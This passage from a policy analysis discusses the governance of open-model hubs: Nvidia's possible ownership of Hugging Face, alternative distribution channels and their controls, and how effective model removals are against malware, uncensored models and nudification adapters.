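The department is asking about competition, but control over distribution would also let an owner set safety rules for other companies' models. Nvidia would be an awkward owner because it also publishes models, with more than 500 on Hugging Face. theCUBE Research reports that Nvidia and its rival AMD published more new open-model repositories in 2026 than any other organisations. If Nvidia owned Hugging Face and the hub required a safety test before showing a model in search results, an Nvidia subsidiary would decide whether AMD's or Alibaba's models had passed.

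Even a fair rule would attract suspicion. Suppose the hub gated every model that helped with most of a fixed set of hacking requests, and this rule applied to several Chinese models but none of Nvidia's. The result could be accurate, because developers differ in how much safety training they do. The Chinese developers would still have reason to complain, and the Justice Department would have reason to look into it. Nvidia might well decide that it is safer to have no rule.

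Nvidia also has a commercial reason to favour few restrictions, because it sells the chips that run open-weight models and benefits when people download more of those models. It has already removed the guardrail clause from its own model licence. Huang's promise to support every model builder, read literally, would make it hard to exclude a developer on safety grounds, though the hub could still remove individual models.

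The purchase could also have advantages. Testing models takes computing power, and Nvidia has much more of it than Hugging Face. Extra money would probably help most with work that benefits both uploaders and downloaders, such as scanning, signing, and protecting the site from another intrusion. Nvidia already has a good record on signing.

An independent body could reduce the conflict by writing the rules and choosing the tests, leaving the hub only to apply them. Safetensors is a small precedent, because the Linux Foundation now controls the format while Hugging Face's employees still do much of the work. However, agreeing on a file format is much easier than agreeing on which models are too dangerous to host, and a body funded by the same companies would have some of the same interests.

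### The other channels

A developer or user who dislikes Hugging Face's rules has several alternatives, and their controls vary widely:

| Channel | Controls | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | Removes accounts after complaints | It removed the fake Qwen2 models only after someone had reported them |
| Kaggle | Isolated notebooks for running code, and a trial of automatic signing | Isolation ends when the user downloads the model |
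| Ollama library | Unclear | It offers Llama models without a request form, and still held one poisoned GGUF model in late November |
| Developers' own sites | Meta has a request form, and Nvidia signs its models | Each site covers only what its owner chooses to offer |
| Torrents | The software checks each piece against a hash | There is no scan, gate or removal process |
| Private mirrors | Whatever the organisation running the mirror requires | A mirror can keep a model after the hub removes it |

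Ali and Case found no malware in their samples from ModelScope and Kaggle, probably because attackers favor Hugging Face rather than because the other sites have better checks. If stricter checks drove attackers and uploaders away from Hugging Face, malware could spread on sites that look for it less carefully.

Private mirrors can be stricter than any public hub. A hospital can copy a few approved models to its own server, check their signatures and test results, and block its staff's machines from downloading others. Its staff then keep getting the same files even if somebody breaks into Hugging Face. But the mirror doesn't pass on later warnings, so someone has to check regularly whether the hub has flagged or removed a model since the hospital copied it.

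### Hubs without an operator

A torrent link contains a hash that lets the software check that it has received the right pieces of a file, whoever sends them. Some developers have used torrents openly. The French company Mistral AI, for example, first released its model Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 as a torrent link with almost no explanation.

Volunteers have also built indexes of models shared by torrent, partly to preserve models that hubs might delete. Other developers have experimented with IPFS, a network that also finds files by their hash and can fetch them from any computer that has a copy. These systems are hard to censor because no single company holds the files. A government can press an index's operator to delete a link, but anyone can post that short piece of text elsewhere.

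The same design protects files from tampering. If a user has the right hash, a stranger can't substitute different weights, which is better protection than downloading by model name. The user still has to get the link from someone they trust, because fake links could spread malware and there is no equivalent of Hugging Face's scanners to catch them.

File size limits what a network of volunteers can share. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, so a volunteer whose home connection uploads at 100 megabits per second would need about 35 hours to send one complete copy. A 200-megabyte adapter would take 16 seconds. Volunteers can therefore easily keep nudification adapters in circulation, which is unfortunate for victims because these are the files that harm them most directly. The largest models are harder for volunteers to share and usually need a well-funded host, so a hub's decisions about them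 matter more.

### What happens after a removal

No published study seems to have tracked a group of removed models to see how many reappeared and how many people found them. Hugging Face could do this with its own records by searching for files that share pieces with the ones it has deleted. For now, the evidence comes from individual cases.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, suggests that a removal has little effect when many people want the model and the hub does not object to copies. Runway, which had hosted it on Hugging Face, deleted its repository in August 2024. Users soon re-uploaded it under an account named after the model. In October 2025, *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* grouped that account with Stability AI, the company behind most versions of the model, and the account provided 20% of the group's downloads. This was not a safety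 removal, so Hugging Face had no reason to delete the new copy.

Copies of models that a hub does want to remove seem to reach far fewer people. In the Qwen2 mining campaign, the 30 repositories other than the most popular one averaged about 120 downloads each, including the 19 that appeared after the first removals. The comparison is rough, because some of these counts may be inflated and the later repositories had less time to attract users. Still, it fits the general pattern on the hub, where a new model from an unfamiliar account usually gets little attention.

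The Civitai ban also supports this, since only about a seventh of the models seem to have reached Hugging Face. But the leaked LLaMA weights kept circulating, so a model that enough people want can remain available after every official copy is gone.

Removal also works better when it is quick. Hugging Face's March report cites research by Choksi and colleagues, who found that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's downloads decline exponentially with an average delay of six weeks after release. The share of its downloads that is still to come after t weeks is then

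e^(−t/6).

| Time of removal | Downloads that the removal could still prevent |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 95% |
| 1 week | 85% |
| 6 weeks | 37% |
| 12 weeks | 14% |

Actual downloads don't follow such a smooth curve, and a few models remain popular for years. The table also assumes that nobody finds another copy. Even so, it shows how many downloads a slow complaints process allows. A 48-hour deadline for removing nudification adapters, like the US one for intimate images, would prevent most of their downloads. If Hugging Face acts only after a journalist has found the files, as it has several times, much of the audience may already have them.

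### Casual and determined users

Someone who wants to try an uncensored model out of curiosity will probably search Hugging Face and may give up if it isn't there. A criminal who needs a particular model will look elsewhere, and one surviving copy is enough. The value of a removal therefore depends on which kind of user causes the harm. Making nude images of a classmate is often an impulsive act by someone with little technical skill, so removing the easy tools should prevent a good deal of it. A ransomware group has the resources to search for a model or alter one itself, so a removal would do little more than delay it.

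Deleting a file from the hub works better against malware, because the victims aren't looking for the malicious file and won't follow it to another site. A determined attacker can upload it again, but has to find new victims each time, and Hugging Face can watch for the same file.

Strict rules can also put users who leave the hub at greater risk from malicious files. If Hugging Face banned every uncensored model, some of its users would turn to torrents and small sites where nobody scans the files. The attackers behind the poisoned GGUF models already targeted people looking for uncensored versions, and such attacks would be easier outside the hub. Whether the ban did more good than harm would depend on how many users gave up on uncensored models and how many got them elsewhere, and there are no good figures for either. Gating the models and properly checking each applicant might drive away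 fewer users than a ban, since those with a legitimate purpose could still get a scanned copy.
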